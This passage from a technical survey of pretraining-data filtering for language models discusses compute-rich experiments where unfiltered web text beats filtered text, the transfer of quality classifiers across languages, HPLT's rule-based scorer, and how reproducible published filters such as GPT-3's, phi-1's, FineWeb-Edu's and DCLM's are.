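For training runs of ordinary size, some filtering still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen by a learned filter did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, considered the opposite situation, in which computing is plentiful and text is not. They judged each dataset *D* by the lowest loss that any amount of training could get out of it:

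*L**( *D* ) = the minimum, over model sizes *M* and training lengths *N*, of loss( *D*, *M*, *N* )

They did not have enough computing power to do this for all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool and applied five filters to it. They then trained models on each version, making repeated passes over the data until the models stopped improving or the computing budget ran out.

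| Version of the sample | Share kept | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only, by a fastText classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, including the three filters above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline, with deduplication and its quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

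The models in all the experiments had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on English text from C4, on FineWeb-Edu and on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are filtered web corpora, so the tests should, if anything, favor filtered training data.

With little compute, models trained on the unfiltered sample performed worst. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely to do better on it than on the first four filtered versions, however long it trained. But with enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same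 pattern.

The filtered versions lost because they ran out of new text. A run of 10 billion tokens goes over the unfiltered sample about 15 times, but over DCLM's 14 million tokens about 700 times. To check whether this extreme case was unfair, Mohri and colleagues gave DCLM's pipeline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left, and the unfiltered sample still won. The experiment shows that, for a large enough model, reading a discarded page for the first time is worth more than reading a good page yet again, but it doesn't show that discarded pages are as useful as kept ones.

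This is evidence against rules as much as against classifiers. The limits on repetition and the test for common words are both rules that anyone can read, and each removed about half of the tokens. A builder can understand exactly why a page failed and still get a worse model by dropping that page. Even the language filter led to a worse model, although it removed only pages that failed a test for English (about 72% of the tokens) and loss was measured only on English text.

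### Shuffled words and false statements

Mohri and colleagues then added text that should have been useless. In some experiments, this was additional web pages with the words of each shuffled. In others, it was text strung together from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight random letters. Both additions hurt the smallest model. After about 11 billion tokens of training, however, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, unless the shuffled pages outnumbered the original text by eight to one. At that ratio, its loss was still falling when the experiment ended.

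Shuffled pages can help when they are added to good pages, because they still show which words occur together. Scrambling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the grammar but keeps "France" near "Paris". Nait Saada and colleagues found shuffled text harmful, but they replaced good documents with it and kept the number of training tokens fixed. Here, the good pages were all kept, and the model could train for longer. The random strings contain no information about English, and larger models mostly learned to ignore them.

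When Mohri and colleagues added twice as much shuffled text as original text, the only lasting harm was that the model became worse at predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the document is shuffled. After a few words, a model can distinguish the two kinds of text. A small model may lack the capacity to treat them differently, which would explain why only small models performed worse throughout.

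A page of false statements in good prose is more dangerous, since nothing marks it as different from a true one. Mohri and colleagues give a condition for when filtering helps in such cases. Suppose a share *p* of the training text relevant to a question supports the right answer. Let *k* be the share of wrong text that a filter keeps divided by the share of right text that it keeps. In their simplified model, filtering reduces the error by

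−log( *p* + (1 − *p*) × *k* )

Filtering reduces the error only if *k*, the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text, is below 1. If half the relevant text is right and the filter keeps wrong text half as often as right text, the error falls by 0.29. If 90% of the text is right, the same filter reduces the error by only 0.05. A strict filter that removes nearly every page about France, including true ones, can push *k* above 1 and make the model worse. Quality classifiers probably have a *k* close to 1 for plausible falsehoods, because a fastText model can't check facts.

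To see how common such falsehoods are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for rare keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge the matching pages. On medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was even higher in the other three subjects they report. This brief check covered only four academic subjects, and false claims may be much more common on topics such as politics or diet.

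### What rests on extrapolation

The crossover was measured in samples of up to 10 billion tokens. Any crossover in DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens is a projection. For that projection, Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text only with text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules, and varied the sample and model sizes.

Unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake filtered text when the sample was larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it did so after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, it never overtook filtered text on the largest sample. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the researchers could estimate how much computing each sample size would require if the model grew with the sample.

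They made the estimate in two ways, once by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once by assuming four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations for the full pool, but this agreement is only limited support for the estimate because the two assumptions imply very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter means a model of about 17 trillion parameters that reads the pool some 40 times, while four passes means a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Both are far larger than the largest model in the experiments, which had 7 billion parameters.

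The pool is also 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. Some of the crossing points used in the projection were extrapolated from runs that ended before the unfiltered text had caught up. Duplicates are rare in a small sample and common in the whole crawl, so another pass over the full pool would bring less new text than the experiments suggest. Mohri and colleagues made no projection for DCLM's quality classifier and did not test the methods that builders now combine with filtering, such as repeating the best pages more often or rewriting poor ones.

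For comparison, they put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of the 10³⁰ the projection requires, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computing is the bottleneck. Even at current scales, though, the result gives builders a reason to loosen filters whenever the alternative is to repeat the same text many times. Su and colleagues had already loosened their filters for this reason.

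### The trade-off

Shum and colleagues describe the usual choice as one between rules, which need little computation but often generalize poorly across domains, and trained models, which perform better but either need heavy computation or still depend on human assumptions. But running a filter takes little computation compared with training a language model. Soldaini and colleagues' software applied C4's rules at 122 processor-hours per terabyte, fast enough to process 200 terabytes in about five days on one large machine. Running FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, while one of Su and colleagues' trillion-token test runs took about 41,000. Choosing good rules can also take a lot of computation. Penedo and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 H100 hours to train models that tested their decisions about FineWeb.

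| | Written rules | Rules plus a learned filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | Modest, and varies between corpora | Largest in ordinary training runs, mainly on school knowledge; some everyday reasoning gets worse | Worst with little computing; best when large models must reuse scarce text |
| Running cost | Low | Low for fastText; thousands of GPU hours for FineWeb-Edu's classifier | None, but needs far more training |
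| Readability | Each removal has a reason that anyone can check | Word weights for fastText; no readable reason for scores from embeddings | No removals to explain |
| Repeatability | High with the same code and extracted text | High only with the released model | High with the same crawl and extraction |
| Language coverage | Some rules work only in English; others need new limits | Depends on the training examples and the underlying model | Every language in the crawl |

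## Moving a filter to another language

Caswell and colleagues' objection about languages is almost literally true of DCLM's classifier, which has learned next to nothing about Turkish words. Someone filtering Turkish pages can build a classifier on a multilingual embedding model and use it without training it on Turkish examples, repeat an English recipe with Turkish examples, or write rules that need no labeled examples.

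### A classifier that had never seen French

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier can sort pages in a language missing from its training examples. The experiments used FineWeb2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb. Each page was turned into an embedding of 768 numbers by XLM-R, a model that was trained on text in about 100 languages and tends to give translations similar embeddings. A small neural network then learned to tell positive examples from random FineWeb2 pages. The positive examples were mainly instructions with answers, so this is a reference-set classifier much like DCLM's.

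Researchers trained classifiers on different groups of languages and used each one to select French pages. For each selection, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens and tested it on eight French tasks.

| Languages of the classifier's training examples | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.5% |
| French | 40.9% |
| French, with a different random sample of examples | 40.1% |
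| Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan | 40.6% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 41.5% |

The Nordic classifier improved French training data without any French examples, so the strict form of the objection fails here. But this doesn't show that Nordic examples are better than French ones, because the Nordic classifier beat the French one by only 0.6 points, and drawing a new random sample of examples for the French classifier lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The Nordic classifier's lead of 2.0 points over unfiltered text is harder to attribute to chance, although Turki and colleagues trained only one model per filter and had no confidence intervals.

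The same caution applies to the paper's other main finding, that pooling examples from many languages beats training the classifier on the target language alone. In Spanish, the model trained on text selected by the pooled classifier scored 1.0 points higher than the one that used the Spanish classifier, but only 0.2 points higher than one that used a second Spanish classifier, trained on a different sample. In Arabic, pooling raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while a new sample changed it by 0.3. Filtering with the classifier trained on Arabic alone gave 37.1% accuracy, the same as unfiltered text.

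### What carries over between languages

Turki and colleagues can't tell whether their classifiers recognize good writing in general or formatting that the positive examples share across languages, such as Wikipedia markup and the templates of instruction data. Formatting is a plausible explanation because about 99% of the positive examples available in each of the four Nordic languages come from the Aya Collection, a very large set of instructions and answers generated from templates. Around twenty languages, including Norwegian and Icelandic, have exactly 3,572,365 Aya examples each, which suggests that they are translations of the same texts. A Nordic classifier and a French one may therefore have learned from nearly the same examples.

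The rankings also suggest that the examples matter at least as much as the language. A classifier trained on Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, none of them related to French, ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The one trained on Romance languages without French reached only 0.71. Turki and colleagues suspect that Spanish and Italian grammar misled it, but it had also learned from a wider range of positive sources. When a classifier for all the Romance languages, French included, switched to those sources, its correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Changing the reference set thus altered the ranking more than leaving out French did. (The Nordic classifier's ranking hardly changed after the same switch, so this can't be the full explanation.)

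The classifiers can score the same page very differently. A French shop page announcing an empty cart scored 0.67 with the French classifier and 0.00 with the Nordic one, and the lower score seems right. The Romance classifier without French gave 0.99 to a psalm that the French one had scored at 0.00. Turki and colleagues picked these pages because their ranks had changed so much, so they are weak evidence about the typical page.

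*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* describes a way to move even DCLM's classifier to other languages. The researchers had a language model translate about five million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. The translation took about 750 hours on H100 chips.

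They also trained a version of the FineWeb-Edu filter on English pages alone and used it on 21 languages. A model trained on the filtered text was clearly better than one trained on text selected without a learned filter, and adding the other languages to the classifier's training helped only slightly. For languages outside the classifier's training data, its scores still followed the English criteria when the researchers compared them with language models' judgments. This is good evidence that a classifier can apply an English standard to other languages, but not that a rubric about school curricula suits web pages in every language. The researchers found no harm on benchmarks of regional and cultural knowledge, but they did not train models to test the filter on the rarest languages, which have few benchmarks and little text.

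The embedding model, rather than the classifier, therefore limits which languages the filter can handle. Turki and colleagues tested four languages, all well represented in XLM-R's training data. Newer embedding models cover more than 1,800 languages, but probably with little training data for many of them.

### Repeating a recipe with local examples

Training a separate classifier for each language avoids this reliance on transfer, but requires good examples in each one. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* uses this approach in 20 languages to build FineWeb2-HQ. Each classifier was trained on up to 80,000 positive examples and an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages. In Chinese, German and French, models trained on the top 10% of pages needed about a sixth of the training tokens to match the unfiltered baseline's final scores.

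The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the researchers kept 56% and 65% of pages because a stricter filter would have left too little text. Turki and colleagues later tried keeping 10% and 20% of the Arabic pages and repeating them, but the resulting models were worse than with 56%. A good classifier is of limited use in a language with too little text to discard much of it.

The method also depends on which positive examples are available in each language. One source was a collection of exam questions in 44 languages, whose German part consists mostly of questions from driving tests. Classifiers trained on that collection alone produced worse language models than using no classifier. For Danish, the researchers couldn't build a classifier without the Aya Collection. The positive examples also included translated questions from MMLU, which was one of the benchmarks used to test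 the models. To check for leaked test questions, the researchers removed documents that shared long word sequences with the French benchmarks, and the filtered text still produced better models than the unfiltered text.

### An accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 0

In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of English recipe on Arabic. They first trained three fastText classifiers on different examples of good and bad text. People then labeled 50 pages of Common Crawl's plain text and 50 pages of text extracted from HTML, with labels decided by majority vote.

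| Classifier | Examples of good text | Supplied text: accuracy | Supplied text: F1 | Extracted text: accuracy | Extracted text: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wikipedia | 94% | 0% | 58% | 16% |
| B | Wikipedia and two other Arabic corpora | 92% | 0% | 70% | 55% |
| C | Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | 56% | 21% | 92% | 92% |

Accuracy counts every correct decision, including correct rejections. F1 ignores correct rejections:

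F1 = 2 × good pages kept / (2 × good pages kept + bad pages kept + good pages rejected)

A filter that keeps no good pages has an F1 of 0, however many bad pages it rejects. The figures imply that only three of the 50 pages of supplied text were good. Classifier A missed every good page but made only three mistakes, so there were at most three good pages. Classifier C made 22 mistakes, and its F1 of 21.43% is possible only if it kept three good pages, so there were at least three. Classifier A must therefore have rejected all 50 pages, 47 of them correctly.

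Classifier C kept 25 pages from each set. Of these, 22 were good in the extracted text, but only three were good in the supplied text. Both sets were in the same language, so a filter can fail to transfer even between two ways of extracting text from web pages. The exact scores mean little, though, because one of the sets had so few good pages.

AlOtaibi and colleagues also repeated FineWeb-Edu's recipe, but used a different language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to label 100,000 Arabic pages. They tried the rubric in English and in Arabic on a sample of 10,000 pages, and chose the English prompt because Qwen followed it better. Qwen gave lower scores with the Arabic prompt, so a builder who translates a rubric and keeps the old threshold will end up with a stricter filter.

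A model trained on Arabic text without a learned filter averaged 34.0% on ten tasks. Filtering with classifier C raised the average to 34.3%, and filtering with the educational classifier raised it to 34.7%. Three models trained on random samples of the educational selection had scores with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, so classifier C's gain could easily be chance and the educational classifier's gain is only suggestive.

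### Agreement with a teacher

For *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) wanted to remove Turkish pages that were grammatical but worthless, such as gambling promotions, which their written rules let through. They wrote that no ready-made Turkish quality classifier existed, although the FineWeb2-HQ team had already released a filtered Turkish corpus and the code used to produce it.

They had a language model score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5 and trained a fastText classifier on the scores, but its accuracy was only about 54%. A Turkish version of BERT, a neural network, matched the language model's score exactly for 70.7% of documents and came within one point for 93.9%. It was too slow to run on the whole corpus, so they trained a new fastText classifier on about 480,000 of its decisions to keep or discard a page. The new classifier made the same decision as BERT on 94.4%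 of new pages and ran about 90 times as fast.

The student's 94.4% can't be compared directly with the teacher's figure, so it doesn't show that the student judges pages better. The student chose between two outcomes, which is easier than choosing among six scores, as the teacher did. The student was also scored against a different standard, the teacher's own decisions, including the wrong ones. Yılmaz and colleagues say the speed-up loses no accuracy, but agreement with the teacher can't establish that.

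Suppose the teacher agrees with the language model on whether to keep or discard 90% of pages. If the student departs from the teacher only on pages where the teacher matched the language model, the student agrees with the language model on 84.4% of pages. If it departs only where the teacher didn't match, it agrees on 95.6%. Agreement can also look high when one outcome dominates, as with the Arabic classifier that rejected everything. None of these figures measures agreement with a Turkish reader's judgment. They show that fastText can quickly reproduce the decisions of a slow filter, which is useful if the slow filter works well.

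### Rules that adjust to each language

HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual corpora, uses written rules instead. Its filter is *Web Docs Scorer*, by the developer pablop16n, which gives each document a score from 0 to 10:

score = (0.8 × *L* + *S* + *X*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (*p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅) / 3

*L* is the share of letters in passages that match the document's main language, on a scale of 0 to 10. *S* adds 0.1 for each long paragraph, up to 1, and *X* adds up to 1 for a very long one. The *p*s range from 0 to 1 and fall when a document has too many web addresses, digits, unusual symbols or repeated paragraphs, or too much or too little punctuation. The two lowest, *p*₁ and *p*₂, multiply the rest, so one severe fault can give a low score to a page that is otherwise fine.

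One Chinese page in the documentation consists largely of menu items and web addresses full of numbers. It gets 6.5 for the first bracket (*L* = 8, *S* = 0.1, *X* = 0), but only 0.44 for its addresses and 0.56 for its digits, so its final score is about 1.5. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, discarded every document that scored below 5, and a user can see from the subscores why a page failed.

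The developer set the limits by hand for Spanish, where punctuation marks should number between 0.9% and 2.5% of letters. A typical Korean document has 7.3%, so the Spanish limits would penalize perfectly good Korean. To adapt them, the software takes 10,000 documents in the new language, keeps the half that best match that language according to a language identifier, and finds their median ratio of punctuation to letters. Then

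new limit = Spanish limit × (new median / Spanish median)

The median share of punctuation is 2.4% in Spanish and 3.2% in Russian, so the acceptable range for Russian becomes 1.2% to 3.3%. The program adapts the limits for digits and symbols in the same way. For paragraph lengths it inverts the ratio of the medians, because languages that need fewer letters for the same content have more punctuation per letter. A paragraph counts as very long at 1,000 letters in Spanish and at 369 in Japanese. If a language has no median of its own, the program averages the medians of related languages with the same script.

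This method needs no examples of good and bad pages, but it assumes that the typical page is about equally good in every language. If half of a language's pages were keyword lists, the median would shift toward them and the filter would keep more of them. The method also depends on a trained language identifier. After speakers inspected samples of the later HPLT corpus, Oepen and colleagues estimated that 66% to 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, and such documents can still get the full score for *L*.

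Like the CRED metrics, the scorer seems best at catching obvious junk, since a model trained on its highest-scoring Spanish text was not clearly better than one trained on a random sample. Oepen and colleagues plan to add scores from several learned classifiers to the next release.

### Where rules depend on the language

Fixed rules can fail in a new language just as a classifier can. Besides the English word list, Gopher's rules include a limit on mean word length, which makes little sense in Chinese because it doesn't put spaces between words. Burchell and colleagues required an average of five words per segment (roughly a paragraph), or ten characters for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They also required at least 500 characters per document in every language, although 500 Chinese characters express far more content than 500 Spanish ones.

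Even when rules run in a new language, they may not help. AlOtaibi and colleagues applied FineWeb's rules to Arabic and trained a model at each stage of filtering. Accuracy was 33.6% on raw text, 34.0% after some of the rules and 33.7% after all of them. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Text datasets are checked least in the languages that have the least text. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) examined the Somali part of Burchell and colleagues' cleaned corpus and found that 17.3% of documents were exact duplicates, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. A repair program changed at least one character in 56.1% of the documents that remained after deduplication and a length limit.

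Dahir had no labeled Somali examples to train a classifier on, so he wrote a rule based on Wikipedia. It calculates the share of a document's distinct five-character sequences that appear anywhere in 2,221 of the longer Somali Wikipedia articles, and drops the 15% of documents with the lowest share. The rule is easy to understand, but it has the weakness of any filter that compares pages with a reference set. It removed 20.6% of the Somali Wikipedia articles still in the corpus but only 5.8% of the documents from CC100, perhaps because encyclopedia articles contain more foreign names.

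## Attempts to rebuild a filter from what was published

AlOtaibi and colleagues could try FineWeb-Edu's recipe on Arabic pages because Penedo and colleagues had published their prompt. Anyone who reuses a filter depends on what its builders release. Caswell and colleagues objected that learned filters "cannot be replicated between works unless a public implementation is released". But a public implementation makes only some kinds of replication possible.

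### Rerunning, retraining and repeating

A group can run a released model on new pages. It can also retrain the model on the original examples to see whether it gets much the same classifier. Or it can repeat the whole process by collecting and labeling new examples and training a classifier on them.

| What a group needs | To rerun the model | To retrain it | To repeat the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
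| Trained weights | Yes | Only to compare | Only to compare |
| Training examples and labels | No | Yes | No, it makes new ones |
| Training code and settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random seed | Only if selection is random | Yes, for an exact match | No |
| Labeling prompt and labeling model | No | No | Yes, for a rubric classifier |
| Text extractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
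| Crawl snapshot | Only to recover the same pages | Only to recover the same pages | Only to recover the same pages |

Rerunning a published classifier gives a page the same score only if the input is the same. The software described in NVIDIA's *fineweb edu* has one setting for how many characters of a page to read and another for lower-precision arithmetic, and either could push a borderline page across the threshold. The text extractor can matter more, because it determines how much menu text and other clutter reaches the classifier. When Reflection AI tested DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers for Beam, the pages had presumably gone through the company's own parser. Some of their poor results could come from this difference in text extraction.

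Knowing which classifier was used doesn't tell a reader the threshold either. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model, filtered DCLM's corpus with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, keeping pages that scored above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. For synthetic textbooks, the thresholds were 2.0 and 2.3. FineWeb-Edu's own threshold of 3 applies to rounded scores, so it is effectively about 2.5, and a group that applied 3 to the unrounded scores would keep fewer pages.

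### Three versions of GPT-3's filter

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3's filter in one paragraph and one line of code. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and turns the sum into a probability, on hashed tokens. They then kept a page if

np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score

The function belongs to NumPy, a Python library, and its output exceeds a number *x* with probability (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. The chance of keeping a page is therefore

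(2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 0 has a 0.2% chance of being kept, a page with 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and a page with 0.9 has a 42% chance. The line of code is more informative than a verbal description would have been, because a reader told only to draw from a Pareto distribution might use the textbook version, whose values start at 1, and write a filter that keeps every page.

The rest of the paragraph is less exact. Brown and colleagues first write that they used WebText as their proxy for good documents, but a few sentences later they describe the positive examples as a collection of datasets "such as" WebText, Wikipedia and books. They don't give the number of examples, the proportions of the sources, the crawl snapshot or the number of hash buckets. Later researchers had to fill these gaps, and did so in different ways.

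| | OpenAI's original | Gao | Gururangan and colleagues | Lucy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | WebText, or WebText with Wikipedia and books | OpenWebText2 | Equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3 | The same |
| Negative examples | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Common Crawl from September 2019 | The same |
| Model | Logistic regression on hashed tokens | fastText | Logistic regression on hashed words and word pairs | The same |
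| Selection | Random, with a setting of 9 | Random, with settings from 1 to 8 | None, because they studied the scores | The top 10%, or all but the bottom 10% |

Gao followed the sentence about WebText, and Gururangan and colleagues followed the longer list. OpenAI never released WebText, so both used a public imitation of it. The choice of reading affects what the filter favors. Lucy and colleagues reused Gururangan and colleagues' filter and also trained a version on OpenWebText2 alone, and the two favored different topics and occupations.

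Gururangan and colleagues published the code and settings for their version, including the random seed. They took 80 million words from each of the three sources and 240 million from the crawl, then tried 100 random combinations of settings and chose the one that best separated the two classes. Every combination they tried used sequences of at least two words, although OpenAI's description mentions only tokens. The resulting classifier reached an F1 of 90.4% on new text from its own sources, but two classifiers can both separate such examples well and still rank ordinary web pages differently.

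Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how closely any of these versions matches the original because, as Gao notes, OpenAI released neither the data nor the models. One indirect comparison is the share of text each filter discarded. Gao's version discarded 91.98% of documents at a setting of 7 and 93.15% at 8, so it would probably have discarded about 94% at OpenAI's setting of 9. OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its crawl data. Gao's version would have kept more than four times as large a share, which suggests that its scores were generally higher. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure may count bytes instead of documents and may include deduplication, though deduplication shrank OpenAI's datasets by only 10% on average.

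Lucy and colleagues' strict setting also departs from OpenAI's procedure by keeping every page that scores at least 0.1925 under the rebuilt classifier. Under OpenAI's rule, a page with a score of 0.1925 would have about a 0.5% chance of being kept. A fixed cutoff is reasonable in an audit that compares several filters, but it means the audit shows which pages the classifier ranks highly, not which pages OpenAI trained on.

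Even rerunning the filter with OpenAI's own weights would not reproduce the original selection, because the filter uses random numbers. With new random numbers, only 42% of the kept pages with a score of 0.9 would pass again. The new selection would have nearly the same mix of pages, which is probably all that matters for training a model, but it would be of little use for finding out whether GPT-3 was trained on a particular page.

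### phi-1's textbook filter

Three years later, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, described a filter for phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python code. They started with 35 million code files and samples, containing about 35 billion tokens. They had GPT-4 judge about 100,000 of these files and samples for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a random forest to predict these judgments from embeddings and used it to filter the collection down to about 6 billion tokens.

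Others had good reason to want the filter. A model with 350 million parameters solved 12.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, when trained for 96,000 steps on the unfiltered code, and 17.7% when trained for 36,000 steps on the filtered code.

An anonymous early draft of *QuRating* (2023) called the details of Gunasekar and colleagues' method "unknown". That was too strong, and the published version, by Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), leaves it out. Gunasekar and colleagues name the source of the code, the size of the labeled sample, the labeling model, the central instruction and the type of classifier. They say they withheld some details for proprietary reasons, but those details concern the synthetic textbooks they added to the filtered code.

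Still, their account of the filter omits the threshold, the scale for GPT-4's judgments, the version of GPT-4, and the exact model that produced the embeddings. An outsider could build a similar filter and choose a threshold that keeps about a sixth of the tokens, as theirs did, but couldn't tell whether it kept the same sixth without their scores or a list of the files they kept.

### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM released

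FineWeb-Edu's builders published far more. The release page, Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier*, includes the trained weights (438 megabytes), the labeling prompt, the training arguments, and the scripts for training and running the model. It also links to Llama 3's scores. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone modify and redistribute the files. Hugging Face's blog post *FineWeb* directs readers to the exact scripts for the earlier processing steps.

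This is enough to retrain the classifier. It is probably enough to repeat the recipe too, because Common Crawl is public and anyone can download Llama 3. The page's history lists updates to the training and scoring scripts, so a group that retrains the classifier should record which version it used.

NVIDIA has repeated part of FineWeb-Edu's method. NVIDIA's *classifiers.fineweb_edu* describes a classifier trained on the same text samples as FineWeb-Edu's, but with scores from NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. NVIDIA trained a second classifier on scores from Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested both of these relabeled classifiers with their Wikipedia-style rewrites.

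In those tests, the three classifiers gave the original pages almost identical average scores, but rewriting the pages raised the scores from the two relabeled classifiers more than those from the third. Replacing the labeling model therefore seems to have preserved the filter's average scores but made it more sensitive to style, unless NVIDIA also changed something else in the training.

Equal averages also don't show that the classifiers keep the same pages. To check, someone would have to apply each classifier to one large sample, keep the same share of pages with each, and count the pages they have in common. Retraining FineWeb-Edu's classifier several times on Llama 3's own scores, with a different seed each time, would give a fair baseline, since those copies would disagree only by chance. Such a test should take little compute, because training adjusts only a linear regression on top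 of a fixed embedding model.

Li and colleagues released DCLM's fastText classifier, pool of crawled text and filtering code, and other groups have used all three. Mohri and colleagues, for instance, drew samples from the pool and ran the code on them. Because they started with the same text and used the same software, differences between their results and DCLM's can't come from misreading a description of the pipeline.

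Retraining DCLM's classifier is harder than running it because retraining requires the same 400,000 examples. The names of the sources don't identify these examples, since the negatives were a random sample of the web and the positives include only some posts from ExplainLikeImFive. The effect of a different sample is uncertain, but when Turki and colleagues redrew the examples for their French classifier, the resulting language model's accuracy changed by 0.8 points.

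### What weights alone can't do

A group that has only a filter's weights can still score any text, audit the filter and test it on altered pages. Much of what researchers know about DCLM's classifier comes from such work. With fastText weights, a group can also make some repairs, such as setting the end marker's influence to zero.

Weights are much less helpful for finding the source of a preference, such as the apparent preference of DCLM's filter for shorter pages. A researcher with the training examples could check whether short answers in the reference set caused it, then retrain the classifier with longer answers or with negatives of matching length. Someone with only the weights could try to correct each score for length, but this could also penalize short pages that deserved their scores.

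FineWeb-Edu's labels also let anyone check, for the 460,000 labeled pages, whether a bad score came from Llama 3 or from the small model that imitates it. Llama 3's mistakes call for a better prompt or labeling model, while the small model's mistakes call for more labeled examples or a stronger classifier.

Adapting a recipe also requires more than the classifier's weights. FineWeb-Edu's weights would have been of little use for Arabic because the classifier uses an English embedding model, but its labeling prompt worked with a different labeling model and Arabic pages.

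### Labeling models that change or disappear

Reproducing a rubric classifier requires the model that labeled its examples, which may not remain available. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 to compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria, such as educational value. OpenAI offered this version only through its online service. It can withdraw such versions at any time, and a newer model with a similar name may give different answers to the same prompt.

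Publishing the labels solves part of this problem. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues released GPT-3.5's answers, their prompts and their trained model, so others can retrain the classifier without GPT-3.5. But if GPT-3.5 is no longer available, nobody can use it to label pages in another language or test whether it favored a certain style. Llama 3 is safer in this respect because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using it.

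A labeling model can also give the same document different labels on different runs. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style and compared GPT-3.5's rankings with their own. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of documents and −1 if they disagree on every pair. When GPT-3.5 scored each document separately, tau averaged 0.61 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06. When it compared the documents in pairs, tau averaged 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

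A deviation of 0.06 corresponds to only one or two of the 45 pairs changing order, and ten documents are too few for a reliable estimate. But the results varied even when the model, prompt and documents stayed the same, so a group that repeats a recipe exactly should still expect slightly different labels. FineWeb-Edu's labels are separate scores, which were the less stable kind in this test.

### Written rules change too

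Written rules need no training examples or labeling model, but they can have many settings, and a paper may not report all of them. Machine translation researchers had this problem with the BLEU score, which depends on details such as how the software splits text into words. SacreBLEU, a standard program for calculating BLEU, therefore prints a signature that lists the settings. Caswell and colleagues copied the idea for CRED, their metrics for repetitive text.

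CRED needs signatures because it is a family of metrics. Users must choose the length of the character sequences, the smoothing, the correction for document length and the threshold. Caswell and colleagues also released each classifier in two versions, one tuned for data balanced between good and bad documents and one for data that is 75% clean. Without signatures, two papers could both report filtering with CRED but have removed different documents.

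A similar signature for a learned filter could identify the exact weights file, the text extractor, the maximum input length and the threshold, including any rounding. Others could then rerun the filter exactly, but the signature wouldn't help them retrain the model.

Gopher's rules have no signature, and copies of them have come to differ from the original. Lucy and colleagues used the version written for Dolma and noticed that it tested the median word length, whereas the original rule tests the mean. Suppose 60% of the words on a page have four characters and the other 40% are web addresses with thirty. The original rule would remove the page because the mean, 14.4, is over Gopher's limit of 10, but Dolma's version would keep it because the median is only 4. Lucy and colleagues changed the rule back to the mean, and it then removed only 0.9% of the pages in their sample, so the error probably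 had little effect on Dolma.

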